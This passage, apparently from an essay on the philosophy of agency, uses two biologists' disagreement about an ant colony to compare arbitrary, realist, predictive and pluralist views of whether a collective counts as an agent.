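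Suppose two biologists disagree about an ant colony. One calls the colony an agent because it finds short routes to food, and the other says only the ants are agents, because no ant compares the routes. If the choice of frame is arbitrary, they can state their frames and stop arguing, since neither is wrong. A biological realist would ask whether the colony produces and maintains itself, and whether it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings by its own norms. If it does, the colony and the ants could both be agents, even if calling the colony an agent made nothing easier to predict.

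Someone who judges frames by how well they predict would want an experiment. The biologists could block the shortest route and see whether "the colony takes the shortest open route" predicts the new traffic as well as a much longer description of the individual ants does. A colony-level description might match the longer one for foraging but not for defending the nest.

A pluralist would first ask why someone wants to know whether an ant colony is an agent. If the goal is to keep ants out of a kitchen, they need to know which description predicts the ants' route. But to find out whether something can be good or bad for the colony as a whole, they need to know whether the colony maintains itself, and an experiment that blocks the ants' route will not show that.
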